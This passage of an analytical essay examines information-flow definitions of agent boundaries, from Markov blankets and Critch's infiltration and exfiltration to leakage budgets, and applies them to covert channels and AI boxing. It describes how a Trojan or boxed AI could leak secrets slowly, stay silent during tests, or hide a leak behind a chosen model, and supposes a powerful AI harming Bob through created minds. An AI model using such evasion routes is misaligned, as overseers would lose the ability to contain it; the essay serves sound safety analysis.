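A real influence can also have a capacity of exactly zero. Suppose a thermometer rounds to the nearest degree, the room is at 24.3°C and random fluctuations never exceed 0.1°C. If WebTax can warm the sensor by only 0.05°C, the temperature never exceeds 24.45°C and the display always reads 24. Anyone who sees only the display learns nothing about WebTax's activity, however long they watch. Digital circuits depend on the same effect. They treat one range of voltages as a 0 and another as a 1, so small disturbances are removed at each step instead of building up.

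The result depends on the noise being bounded. Suppose instead that the fluctuations are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1°C, so that large ones are rare but possible. The display then reads 25 about 2.3% of the time when WebTax is idle and 6.7% of the time when it is busy. If WebTax is idle and busy equally often, each independent reading carries about 0.0085 bits. Leaking a 256-bit key then takes about 30,000 readings, or a little over eight hours at one reading per second. Noise helps the receiver here, because without it the display would never change.

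Engineers usually model thermal noise as Gaussian, and under that model a threshold makes a channel extremely slow but doesn't completely close it. If the threshold were 20 standard deviations away, a random fluctuation would cross it about once in 10⁸⁸ readings, which is effectively never for Bob's purposes.

A threshold also protects only against a receiver that can't use a more sensitive instrument. The thermometers in the BitWhisper experiment reported whole degrees, which probably helps explain why they detected nothing beyond 40 centimetres. The warm air spread further than that, and an attacker with a better thermometer might detect it from further away. Bob can rely on rounding if Preparer's program sees only the rounded number, but not if Preparer can choose the instrument.

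No signal can travel faster than light, so nothing WebTax does can affect a machine 30 metres away for the first 100 nanoseconds, or a receiver on the Moon for about 1.3 seconds. During that interval, no receiver can detect what WebTax has just done, however sensitive it is. Quantum entanglement doesn't get around this limit, because although measurements on two entangled particles can give matching results at any distance, neither experimenter can use them to send a message. The delay between two computers in the same office is too short to protect a tax return. On the standard account of the expanding universe, however, light that leaves the Earth today will never reach sufficiently distant galaxies, so a receiver there could never detect what WebTax does now.

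## Agent boundaries defined by information flow, and what leakage does to them

Some researchers use the pattern of information flow to define where an agent ends and its surroundings begin, whereas Lampson started with a program whose boundary was already known and wanted to stop information leaking across it. A perfectly sealed machine is physically implausible, and if some information always leaks, these researchers' definitions have to specify how to measure the leakage and how much of it to accept.

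### Markov blankets

The usual starting point is the Markov blanket, a set of variables which, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's work on statistical networks in the 1980s. If μ is the inside, η the outside and b the blanket, the condition is

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

Suppose sugar in the water affects a bacterium's internal chemistry only by changing the state of receptors on its membrane. The sugar level and the chemistry are then correlated. But a biologist who already knows the state of the receptors can't predict the chemistry any better by measuring the sugar as well.

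The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets central to his free energy principle, which treats a system with such a blanket as if it were making inferences about its surroundings. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) argue that the literature on this principle confuses a tool for reasoning within a statistical model with a physical boundary between an agent and its environment.

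Abram Demski raised another difficulty in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), crediting the argument to Sam Eisenstat. If each variable describes a fixed place, no fixed set of variables can surround a grasshopper that jumps left or right depending on what it sees. Demski partly withdrew the objection after a reader pointed out that variables need not describe fixed places. For example, the temperature of the grasshopper's skin is a single variable wherever the skin is. It remains unclear whether variables chosen this way keep the causal structure needed to describe an agent's inputs and outputs.

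### Critch's definition

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wanted a definition that keeps track of direction. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), he divides the state of the whole world at each moment into four parts:

- V, the viscera, is the inside of the system.
- A, the active boundary, consists of features that the viscera mainly control, such as actions.
- P, the passive boundary, consists of features that the environment mainly controls, such as perceptions.
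- E, the environment, is everything else.

For Bob, the viscera V would include his thoughts, A his speech and movements, and P the signals from his eyes and ears. The parts need not be separate regions of space, but together they fully describe the world. In the ideal case, the environment affects the viscera only through P, and the viscera affect the environment only through A.

To measure departures from this ideal, Critch uses conditional mutual information. I(X;Y|Z) is the average number of bits that X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. With primes marking the next time step, the two leaks are

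infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Agg combines the values from all the time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is what the environment reveals about the system's next state beyond what the system's current state reveals. Exfiltration is the same quantity with the system and environment swapped. If WebTax is the system, the finished tax form belongs to A, and a signal sent through the processor load is exfiltration. Lampson wanted to prevent only exfiltration, since confinement allows information to flow in.

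A living system in Critch's sense must have a boundary and viscera that carry out a decision-making process that keeps the whole arrangement going, including the boundary itself.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of agency, liked the post but doubted that every boundary divides neatly into actions and perceptions, because both sides may control the same feature. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Garrabrant found this solution too approximate.

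### Why the separation is only approximate

Critch calls his boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket" and does not require either leak to be zero. Demski remarks that it therefore isn't strictly a Markov blanket, which requires exact independence. Critch allows approximation because real environments and viscera influence each other directly, and he wants a definition that real organisms can meet.

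Requiring a perfect boundary would also amount to requiring that a simple description of the system be perfect. Critch's decision rule takes the present V, A and P, but not E, and gives the probabilities of the next V and A. If the rule describes the system perfectly, then someone who knows V, A and P can't predict the next V and A any better by also knowing E, so the conditional mutual information is zero at every step. This is Critch's corollary that a perfect decision rule requires zero infiltration. He expects almost every decision rule to be somewhat wrong, because it leaves out direct influences from the environment.

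One can also calculate how wrong. Among the measures of error Critch suggests is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average number of bits of extra surprise from predicting with the rule instead of the true probabilities. Although Critch doesn't say so, this error splits exactly into two parts:

error of a rule = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P) + its divergence from the best rule

The best rule uses the true probabilities of the next V and A given only the present V, A and P. For that rule the second term is zero, so the infiltration at each step is the smallest error any rule can achieve. If 0.01 bits get in at a step, the best rule is wrong by 0.01 bits. A small leak therefore makes the description only slightly worse, and Critch's definition can still apply to weakly coupled systems even if every physical system is coupled to its surroundings.

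### People who reduce their own leakage

Chris Lakin explained Critch's idea for a wider audience in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) and defined a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. He acknowledged that real Markov blankets leak. Viruses in the air can affect people in ways they can't control, and electrical activity in the brain spreads into the surrounding fields.

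Lakin responds that people actively reduce this leakage. They would improve their resistance to viruses if they could do so easily. Someone who suspected that another person could predict their behaviour, and disliked it, would probably start acting less predictably. People want to take in information and then decide how to respond, and to affect the world through deliberate actions rather than by having their minds read.

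The definition can therefore take into account whether a system acts to limit its leaks, as well as how large they are. A rock exchanges heat with its surroundings but does nothing to limit the exchange. However, people can act only against leaks they know about, which was Lampson's difficulty with supervisors. Bob can close his office door to keep a conversation private, but he won't shield his computer's magnetic field if he has never heard of magnetic leaks.

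### What happened and what could have happened

In *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022), Critch applies his definition to AI boxing, the problem of restricting an AI system to specified output channels. He advises defining boundaries by information flow rather than preferences, because observers can often check a boundary "just by counting bits of mutual information between variables". He does not discuss how researchers count bits in covert channels in either of his posts. Applying their methods to his two formulas produces four difficulties that neither Critch nor his commenters raised.

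The first is that mutual information describes what a system does, while capacity describes what it could do. Suppose a switch among the viscera directly controls a light in the environment, without noise. At each step, the system turns the switch on with some fixed probability. The exfiltration per step is the entropy of the switch:

| Share of steps with the switch on | Exfiltration, bits per step | Capacity, bits per step |
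|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

A system that uses the switch in one step out of a thousand leaks about 0.011 bits per step. If it started sending a coded message, it could leak almost ninety times as much through the same switch. A system that never touches the switch has an exfiltration of zero, even though the switch still works. Taking the maximum over time doesn't give a higher figure, because every step has the same low value.

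Critch calculates mutual information from a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. If that distribution included everything an AI system would ever do, the result would reflect a later burst of signalling. But nobody has such a distribution when deciding whether a box is safe, and an estimate based on the system's past behaviour would miss any Trojan that hasn't started signalling yet.

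### Infinite bits from a tiny coupling

With continuous variables and no noise, mutual information can be infinite. Let V be a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose it slightly shifts some quantity in the environment:

E′ = E + εV

The formula for exfiltration assumes that E is known. Someone who knows E and can measure E′ exactly can recover V by calculating (E′ − E)/ε. This works for any ε above zero, even a trillionth. The exfiltration is infinite because V, as an arbitrary real number, has infinitely many digits.

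A lemma in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) covers the general case, in which one continuous random variable is a continuous function of another. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that arbitrarily fine variations in the output can carry all the information in the input.

The figure becomes finite if differences below a certain size don't count. The table compares a full-strength coupling with one a thousand times weaker:

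| Smallest difference that counts | Bits when ε = 1 | Bits when ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.000000001 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| No limit | Infinite | Infinite |

Weakening the coupling by a factor of a thousand reduces the leakage by about 10 bits at any given resolution, but a finer resolution adds back more than that. Saying that a boundary leaks 10 bits per step therefore means little without specifying the resolution.

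Noise has a similar effect. If V and the noise are both Gaussian and have equal power, a coupling of 0.001 leaks only about 0.0000007 bits per step.

Not every coupling between continuous variables has this problem. *GILBO* (2018) gives the example of a number between −1 and 1, where a function that outputs only the number's sign reveals one bit. Converting the number to a standard 32-bit format reveals 26 bits. A computer's digital state therefore has a natural resolution, unlike the temperature of the air around it.

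The definition also needs a time resolution. Critch mentions that one could add a parameter for the length of the time steps, but doesn't think it crucial. Suppose Bob sees a flash, and the signal takes a tenth of a second to get from his eyes to the rest of his brain. With steps of a millisecond, the flash shows up in P before it affects V. But with steps of a second, the flash can start in E and change V by the next step, without having been in P at either step. The flash then counts as infiltration, even though it came in through Bob's eyes.

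Very short steps cause the opposite problem. Light takes about a nanosecond to travel 30 centimetres. If the boundary is a shell 30 centimetres thick and each step lasts half a nanosecond, nothing outside the shell can reach the inside within one step. The direct flow of information from E to V is then exactly zero, even if the shell is only air and the space inside it is empty.

### Small averages and large totals

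Even a leak of a millionth of a bit per step adds up to 1,000 bits over a billion steps, enough for almost four 256-bit encryption keys. If each step lasts a millisecond, a billion steps take less than twelve days.

Critch leaves open how to combine the values from different steps, and offers the average, a discounted average and the maximum as examples. The average can't distinguish a steady trickle from a single large leak. The maximum can, but it makes the trickle look harmless:

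| Leak over a billion steps | Average | Maximum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A millionth of a bit at every step | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 bits in one step | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A discounted average gives less weight to later steps, so a program could reduce its score by waiting before leaking. An average over unlimited time is zero for any leak with a finite total, as in one of Moskowitz and Kang's examples.

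Adding up the leakage from each step can also overstate the total if the same information escapes more than once. *Quantification of Integrity* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) gives an example in which a user runs a program that reveals selected bits of a hidden number. The first run reveals one bit, and the second reveals that bit and one more. The sum is three bits, but the user has learned only two. Critch's formula for exfiltration avoids this double counting as long as the environment, E, keeps a record of the first leak, because the formula treats everything already in E as known.

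### What an observer would have to know

Treating all of E as known causes a problem of its own, because no actual observer knows the state of the entire environment. Suppose V is a secret bit, R is a random bit somewhere in the environment, and the next state of the environment includes

E′ = V XOR R

which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The exfiltration is one bit, since anyone who knows R can work out V. But if R depends on the motion of some air molecules that nobody can track, E′ looks completely random and reveals nothing. The third user's flips in Millen's flip machine hid High's digit in the same way.

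James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, used a similar example to criticise transfer entropy, a popular measure of information flow that is also a conditional mutual information. In their example, each value of a series Y is the XOR of the previous values of Y and a random series X. The transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit per step, although X alone is useless for predicting Y. They explain that conditioning removes information that two sources share and adds information available only from both together. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) calls the idea that conditioning simply subtracts other influences a misunderstanding.

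Critch's measure can also miss a real leak because it removes shared information. Suppose WebTax secretly tells Preparer that Bob earns 90,000. Bob's employer, which is part of E, already has this figure in its payroll records. The measure treats E as known, so the message adds no new information and the exfiltration is zero, even though Preparer has learned Bob's income. Covert-channel researchers avoid this mistake by considering only what Low can observe.

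An experiment with simulated chemicals illustrates how much depends on the choice of what to condition on. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated two reacting and diffusing chemicals that form spots. The spots grow, divide, compete and die, somewhat like simple organisms. Pearson measured how much the average concentration inside a spot revealed about the concentration just outside it, then repeated the calculation with different boundary variables known. Converted into bits, the results were:

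| What is known about the boundary | Dependence between inside and outside, bits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.108 |
| The flow of both chemicals across it | 0.188 |
| The concentrations of both chemicals at it | 0.088 |

A Markov blanket would reduce the dependence to zero, but the dependence rose by 73% once the flow was known. According to Pearson, this happened because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. Similarly, someone who knows how much more Bob earns than his neighbour can work out either income from the other, even if the incomes are otherwise unrelated.

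The dependence almost disappeared when Pearson used a much thicker boundary, a band of the surroundings about as wide as the spot's radius. But it also almost disappeared for disks placed where there was no spot, and a thinner band was enough for these. Pearson concludes that such screening is a property of any field with short-range interactions and isn't specific to organisms. The experiment doesn't refute Critch, because it tested Friston's condition at single moments rather than Critch's step-by-step version. It does suggest that low leakage alone can't identify an agent, and that Critch's definition must rely heavily on its requirement for self-preserving decisions to do so.

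### Whether the inside is cooperating

Capacity is the relevant measure for WebTax, which may be trying to leak information, and for a boxed AI system that might try to communicate with someone outside.

The people Lakin describes are trying to keep information in. An eavesdropper has no partner inside Bob's head, so Bob is like an honest program that leaks through a side channel. Some of Critch's other examples are harder to classify. He counts a national border as a boundary, and a country whose government wants to keep its secrets may still contain spies who cooperate with a foreign receiver.

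Wu, Wagner and Suh (2020) argue in *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* that both mutual information and capacity can understate the danger from a side channel. Capacity does limit the mutual information an accidental leak can convey, because the leak can't convey more than the best possible sender could. But capacity counts only what a sender could transmit reliably, and an eavesdropper may benefit just from guessing correctly more often.

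They recommend a measure that Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) developed in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. Maximal leakage is based on how many times more likely a correct guess becomes after the eavesdropper sees the output. One takes the logarithm of this factor for whichever secret makes it largest, which gives

maximal leakage = log₂ Σ max P(y|x)

where the maximum is over the possible inputs x and the sum is over the outputs y. For a channel that flips some of its binary digits, this is log₂ of twice the probability that a digit arrives intact:

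| Digits flipped | Chance of guessing a random bit | Capacity, bits | Maximal leakage, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.531 | 0.848 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.029 | 0.263 |
| 49% | 51% | 0.0003 | 0.029 |

In the second row, the eavesdropper's chance rises from 50% to 60%, a factor of 1.2, and log₂ 1.2 is 0.263. The capacity is a ninth of that. As the channel gets noisier, the ratio between the two measures grows without limit. Wu and colleagues also found a gap between mutual information and the attacker's gain when they studied how long RSA, a widely used encryption system, takes to decrypt messages.

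Two leaks with almost the same mutual information can also differ enormously in how much they help an eavesdropper. Issa and colleagues give an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. Applied to a random 256-bit key, it compares these two systems:

- One system reveals the whole key if it is a multiple of eight, and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. The mutual information is about 32.2 bits.
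- The other always reveals the first 33 bits of the key and nothing else. The mutual information is 33 bits.

The first system leaks slightly less by this measure, yet it reveals the whole key one time in eight. With the second, the chance of guessing the key is about one in 10⁶⁷. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* explains that an average number of bits is a suitable measure when a channel is used many times, but not when an attacker sees only one or a few outputs. Someone protecting a single secret usually faces that kind of attacker.

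### Whether bits measure harm

For infiltration, the main concern is usually damage, not secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider studied a closely related quantity in computer programs, which they call contamination. It is the information that untrusted inputs contribute to trusted outputs, given the trusted inputs:

contamination = I(untrusted input ; trusted output | trusted input)

Clarkson and Schneider's measure of contamination has the same form as infiltration, with the environment as the untrusted input. They say the measure captures how much of the contaminant is present, not how anyone uses it. If a program outputs the correct answer followed by untrusted text, that text counts as contamination even if the user ignores it.

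A count of bits can therefore be high when nothing is wrong. Random changes in air temperature affect countless molecules in Bob's body, and a detailed enough description would count these effects as infiltration. The count can also be very low when the harm is severe. Suppose that at each step there is a one-in-a-million chance that a bullet will pass through Bob's skin and kill him before the next step. Whether this happens has an entropy of about 0.00002 bits, so it adds at most that much to the infiltration per step.

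Harm can also occur without infiltration. A fraudster who persuades Bob to hand over his savings does so entirely through Bob's ears, which are part of P. A commenter on Lakin's post objected that knowing attacks can come only through the expected inputs, and not through an overlooked side channel, doesn't help much.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to tell which information matters to a system. They imagine scrambling the correlations between the system and its environment, then checking whether the system becomes less able to maintain itself. A bird that has hidden food in one forest would be more likely to die if moved to another, because its memories would no longer match the hiding places. A rock moved to a different field would last about as long as before. Information can also have negative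 value, as it does for a mutant bacterium that detects food but swims away from it.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method measures effects, which a count of bits leaves out. But the result depends on the timescale and on how one defines a system's ability to maintain itself. They use low entropy as the measure of that ability, which works better for deciding whether an organism survives than whether someone has cheated it.

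Critch doesn't treat every boundary crossing as harmful. In *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, an electrician overhears a customer's phone call and joins in with a joke, which technically goes beyond the job but bothers nobody. In the earlier post, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Critch says this violates neither boundary, because each organism's own decision rule led it to open up.

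The DNA still goes directly into the viscera. Alex's decision rule lets us predict that Alex will open its membrane, but not which genes will come in, so the infiltration is above zero. Lakin's definition equates violation with infiltration, so the exchange would count as a violation. We can't distinguish it from an attack by a virus that injects the same amount of genetic information unless we know how the crossing came about as well as how many bits crossed.

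## Definitions of a boundary that allow for leakage

A designer who accepts some leakage still needs a way to tell a working boundary from a failed one. One approach is to limit how much information can escape. But this requires deciding beforehand what is inside the boundary, and it treats every escaping bit as equally important. Other definitions are meant to locate the boundary, or to separate the crossings that matter from those that don't.

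### A leakage budget

Suppose Bob accepts that his shielded computer will leak a little. He could set a leakage budget, under which the boundary holds if an observer with stated equipment learns at most b bits in any period of length T through undeclared paths. A declared path is one that Bob has agreed to, such as the bill. In symbols,

max I(X ; Y | D) ≤ b

X is Bob's private data, Y is what the observer picks up through undeclared paths during the period, and D is what the observer receives through declared paths. The maximum is over everything the programs inside could do. This definition combines channel capacity with a time limit like the one in Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion.

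The very weak signal from the shielded computer had a capacity of about 0.0014 bits per second, or 0.00144 before rounding. At that rate, the channel can leak:

| Period | Bits, at most | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | 5 | One of 32 income bands |
| A day | 125 | A short sentence |
| A week | 870 | Three 256-bit encryption keys |
| A year | 45,000 | Bob's 10,000-bit record, four times over |

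The channel stays within a budget of 10 bits per hour but far exceeds one of 10 bits per week. The right period depends on how long the secret matters. If Bob replaces his 256-bit encryption key every hour and destroys the old one, at most about 5 bits of each key can leak before he destroys it. The whole key can leak if he keeps it for a week.

A real machine can meet a leakage budget but probably can't meet a requirement of zero leakage. The budget also avoids several problems with Critch's measure of exfiltration. It covers what a program could leak, so a Trojan can't pass by leaking nothing during a test. It counts the total over a period, so slow leaks add up. The number of bits is finite because an observer's instruments have limited precision.

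The drawback is that the result depends on the observer. If Preparer found an aerial that improved the signal-to-noise ratio a thousandfold, the unchanged computer would leak about 1.4 bits per second, or more than 5,000 bits an hour, which would exceed its budget.

Bob also has to apply the budget to everything the observer can combine, because checking each leak separately and adding up the results can understate the total. Suppose a fan's noise reveals a secret digit XOR a random digit, and a disk light reveals the random digit. Neither signal alone carries any information about the secret, but an observer who has both can recover it.

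A leakage budget in bits also has to account for declared paths. Suppose Bob lets WebTax publish some statistics, and WebTax hides an encrypted copy of Bob's million-bit file in them. WebTax then needs to leak only the 256-bit key, which takes about two days at 0.0014 bits per second. Under the formula, this leaks at most 256 bits, because an observer with unlimited computing power could have found the key by trying every possibility. A real observer couldn't have done that, so the leaked key gives them the whole file. The budget therefore needs an extra condition on what the observer can compute, or on what programs may put into declared outputs.

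A boundary can meet a leakage budget without containing an agent; for example, a locked safe holding a stone would meet one. Bob can use a budget to test a boundary he has drawn, but not to find out where to draw it.

### Boundaries that come in degrees

Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, gives a boundary a score instead of a pass or fail:

strength = 1 − I(inside ; outside | blanket) / I(inside ; outside)

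The denominator is the total dependence between inside and outside, and the numerator is the dependence that remains once the blanket is known. A strength of 1 means the blanket accounts for all the dependence, and 0 means it accounts for none.

Possati calculates this at every point in a space, whether or not an organism is there. He draws a small sphere and a larger one around each point. The small sphere is the inside, the layer between the spheres is the blanket, and everything beyond the larger sphere is the outside. The score therefore depends on the sizes of the spheres, and Possati describes strength as relative to an observer and a scale.

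A score suits things with real but vague edges, such as a crowd. It can also show how a boundary changes. In Pearson's simulated chemical spots, some correlation between inside and outside remained after he accounted for flow across the edge, and it was about four times stronger in older spots than in the youngest third.

For the same spots, the score depends heavily on the method. Linear correlation gives a strength of 0.38, because the flow accounts for about 38% of what inside and outside share. Mutual information, which Possati's formula uses, gives −0.73, because the dependence between inside and outside rises once the flow is known. Possati recognises that the formula can give values outside the range from 0 to 1, and his algorithm clips them to that range, so a blanket that increases the dependence gets the same score as one that has no effect on it.

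A ratio also doesn't show how much leaks. If inside and outside share 1,000 bits and the blanket accounts for 99% of them, the strength is 0.99 but 10 bits still leak. If they share only 0.01 bits and the blanket accounts for none, the strength is 0 but only 0.01 bits leak, so Bob would be safer with the second boundary.

Possati concludes that an agent can't learn about its surroundings where the blanket's strength is 1. This doesn't follow from the formula, because a strength of 1 excludes only influences that bypass the blanket. If a bacterium's receptors completely screen its chemistry from the sugar in the water, the strength is 1, yet the chemistry still responds to sugar through the receptors.

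### Searching data for boundaries

Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, makes a similar mistake in writing that boundaries have to leak so that agents can learn and cooperate. Bob learns through his eyes and ears, which are part of his boundary, so he can learn without a leak. But Zarncke also turns the idea of an imperfect blanket into a practical test that accepts a boundary if the remaining mutual information is below a small threshold, ε.

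He wrote a program that applies this test to records of many variables over time, without being told which variables belong together:

1. It discards variables that show too little activity.
2. It sorts the rest into N clusters, putting variables that share a lot of information together.
3. It checks whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, ignoring any leftover dependence below ε.
4. If the check fails, it reduces N and tries again.
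5. It divides each successful cluster into inputs, outputs and internal variables.

Zarncke tried this on a simulation of simple controllers in a shared environment. When the controllers interacted or used the same resources, the program quickly merged them into a single agent. A larger ε might keep them apart, but might also split one agent whose parts are only loosely connected. If two close collaborators exchange more information than the parts of a third agent do, no single value of ε will separate the collaborators without also splitting the third agent.

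The program also treated solar panels in different places as one agent, because they all responded to sunlight in the same way. Zarncke came to think that this made sense, but the grouping would be a poor result for anyone who wanted to protect the panels individually, or to protect each of several people who behaved alike.

In Zarncke's tests, variables that rarely changed were often misclassified unless he collected a great many samples. A covert channel that stayed silent during the recording would be even harder to find, since the first step might discard it. He suggests that intervening would reveal more than watching, much as people prod something to see whether it moves away. His program can't yet find agents in real-world data, and the computation it needs grows very quickly with the number of variables.

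### Agents that move

Zarncke's method must also handle agents that move, a difficulty Eisenstat and Demski illustrated with a grasshopper in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*. A fixed set of places can enclose a robot that stands still or follows a known track. But if the robot turns left or right depending on what it sees, a line around the left-hand path will sometimes enclose only empty floor, and a line around both paths will always enclose some empty floor along with the robot.

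Finding out which way the robot went doesn't help, because a Markov blanket is a property of the probabilities before anyone learns the values. One could instead give the robot its own variable, wherever it goes, but that requires first identifying the agent, which was the purpose of the blanket.

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, prompted Demski's partial withdrawal by replying that the argument applies only to "structural" blankets, which are sets of variables that cut a statistical network in two. It does not apply to quantities calculated from many places, such as the temperature of the robot's casing. Wentworth then suggested a counterargument Demski could make, that choosing such a quantity seems to require knowing where the robot is. Demski rejected this because one can know that the temperature of the casing belongs to the blanket without knowing where the casing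 is.

Demski first marked *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* as "no longer endorsed". In a later note, he conceded only that he had wrongly assumed a neat relation between the blanket and a causal model.

Movement and leakage are separate problems for a boundary defined as a fixed set of places. A perfectly sealed robot would still roll out of any such set, while a leaky stone that never moved would stay within one. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other. For example, Pearson's program redrew the outline of every spot in each frame it analysed, so it tracked the spots as they drifted and divided, but inside and outside still depended on each other.

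Researchers have made progress on defining boundaries that move. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines a type of object by how its boundary behaves over time, instead of by which pieces of matter form it. According to Possati, the method can follow boundaries that move, split or merge, and its tests included an advancing flame. The edge of a flame remains recognisable even though the matter there changes constantly.

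### Boundaries that depend on the question

All these methods need someone to choose the variables. Bruineberg and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that a blanket's location depends partly on such choices.

Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, which stretches a muscle. The stretch sends a signal to neurons in the spinal cord, which make the leg kick. The patient's brain can also command the same neurons, and another person could move the leg directly.

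In a network like this, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. The last group is necessary because it affects what one can infer. If the spinal neurons fired and there was no hammer, the brain probably gave the command. The blanket then depends on which variable one calls the inside:

| Inside | Blanket | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
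| The brain's command | The patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer | The doctor's hammer is part of the patient's boundary |
| The spinal neurons | The brain's command, the hammer, the kick and another person moving the leg | The patient's intention is outside, along with the doctor's |

Friston made a similar choice in a simulation of particles that form a cell-like cluster. His method first selected the eight most closely connected particles as the inside, then found the blanket around them. It counted electrochemical connections but ignored the simulation's mechanical forces.

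*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". It argues that agents have to form their own idea of where they end so that they can work out which events their actions caused. Others replied that nobody should expect a theory of agents to provide one boundary for every purpose. They argued that boundaries vary with the assumptions used but are not arbitrary.

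Confinement supports this reply, because the relevant boundary depends on the observer. For another program on the same machine, WebTax's boundary is whatever the operating system enforces, while for someone with a thermometer in the next office, it is the computer's case. Once the observer is specified, whether information crosses the boundary is a matter of fact, just as a car has a definite speed relative to a given object.

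Someone could choose a model that hides a leak. For example, a machine that leaks only through delays appears sealed in a model that leaves out time. If Preparer chose that model, it could truthfully report that nothing had crossed the boundary in the model, while its program kept measuring WebTax's speed. Bob therefore needs to choose the observer and the variables before anyone tests the boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues are right that the mathematics can't determine this choice, but Bob can make it sensibly, according to whom he wants to keep out.

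### Permitted crossings

Measuring leakage isn't enough to distinguish a surgeon from an attacker with a knife, since both cut through the skin. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple uses surgery as an example in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a 2024 exchange with Chris Lakin. A patient may agree to let a surgeon remove a tumour, but an overzealous system that protected every boundary would stop the operation, and the patient could do nothing about it.

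One solution is to define a violation as a crossing that breaks rules the person inside has accepted. Dalrymple calls such rules "boundary protocols" and credits the idea to Critch. Under this definition, a virus attacking a cell would commit a violation, but two cells opening up to exchange DNA would not, even if the same number of bits crossed in each case. Security policies that list the information flows a system allows already work this way.

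Dalrymple thought that boundary protocols would be better than his own simpler approach, but he didn't see how to work out the mathematics. The rules would have to define what counts as consent, who can give it and when it expires. One reader pointed out that for property or local government, law and custom already determine which of several possible boundaries applies, and that this varies from place to place.

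Attackers can also use the channels that a boundary permits. As Vladimir Nesov commented on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, ruling out side channels doesn't help much if attackers can take control through the expected route. Suppose Bob has closed every covert channel, and WebTax returns his tax form with a note asking him to email his records to Preparer for checking. If he believes the note, Preparer gets the records through paths that Bob has permitted.

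Nesov's remark is strongest when the permitted path can carry a lot of information and the person receiving it is easy to mislead. If WebTax can return only numbers in fixed boxes, it has much less room for persuasion, and closing the side channels achieves a lot more. Closing them is also necessary if Bob wants to filter the permitted path, because a filter is useless if the program can bypass it.

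Nesov's own low-level solution is to live inside a computation that receives no input and contains only safe things, perhaps until one is mature enough to handle input. He also described an attack that sends no recognisable message. Someone trying to understand a hostile environment might reconstruct a harmful program from clues and run it as part of their own thinking. Each clue could be harmless and arrive through a permitted path, so rules that check each crossing separately would miss the attack.

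### Harm with and without a crossing

Some boundary crossings need a limit instead of a yes-or-no rule. The reader who raised property and local government also asked how much of a toxin one person can give another before it violates a boundary. Breathing out near someone gives them carbon dioxide, and giving someone a little alcohol is different from giving them a lot. Neither counting bits nor listing permitted substances provides a natural way to set the limit.

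The obvious alternative is to count only harmful crossings as violations. Ordinary breath and random air movements would then be acceptable, but a bullet would not, however little information it carried. Surgery would usually be acceptable too, because it is meant to help the patient. This definition comes closest to what Dalrymple wants, since he hopes to use boundaries to state formal rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation.

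However, someone then has to define harm, which is much harder than measuring a flow of information. The answer can depend on the timescale, since an operation may injure a patient for a month but save their life over a year. Preventing harm can also conflict with respecting autonomy. A surgeon who removes a tumour from a patient who has refused the operation may improve the patient's health, but has still crossed a boundary without permission.

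A deeper problem is that a system can do what a person would most want to prevent even when infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. A counterexample comes from the AI safety literature, where some writers call a person's boundary a membrane. Suppose a powerful AI system wants to hurt Bob but must not affect anything he does or experiences, or take any information from inside him. It could create minds that Bob would care about and make them suffer without letting him know. It might not need to study Bob, because an enemy who knew him before the system existed could tell it which minds to create.

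Whether this harms Bob himself depends on what counts as harm. If people can be harmed only through their experiences, the victims are the created minds, not Bob. But many people think that a person is worse off if their children suffer, even if the person never finds out. On that view, no definition that requires something to cross the boundary can cover every harm. Dropping the requirement would cover this case, but it would turn the definition into a general rule against harm that would not depend on the boundary.

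Extending Bob's boundary to include everything he cares about doesn't work, because people's boundaries would then conflict. If Bob wants to keep an old tree and his neighbour wants to cut it down, the tree would be inside both boundaries, and any decision about it would violate one of them. A more limited proposal extends the boundary only to the decision about what a powerful AI system should want for Bob. Everyone could have this protection without such a conflict, because it covers the system's aims towards each person and not the state of the world. Under the proposal, this extension is necessary but not sufficient for reliable protection against such a system, and the proposal doesn't include a complete definition.

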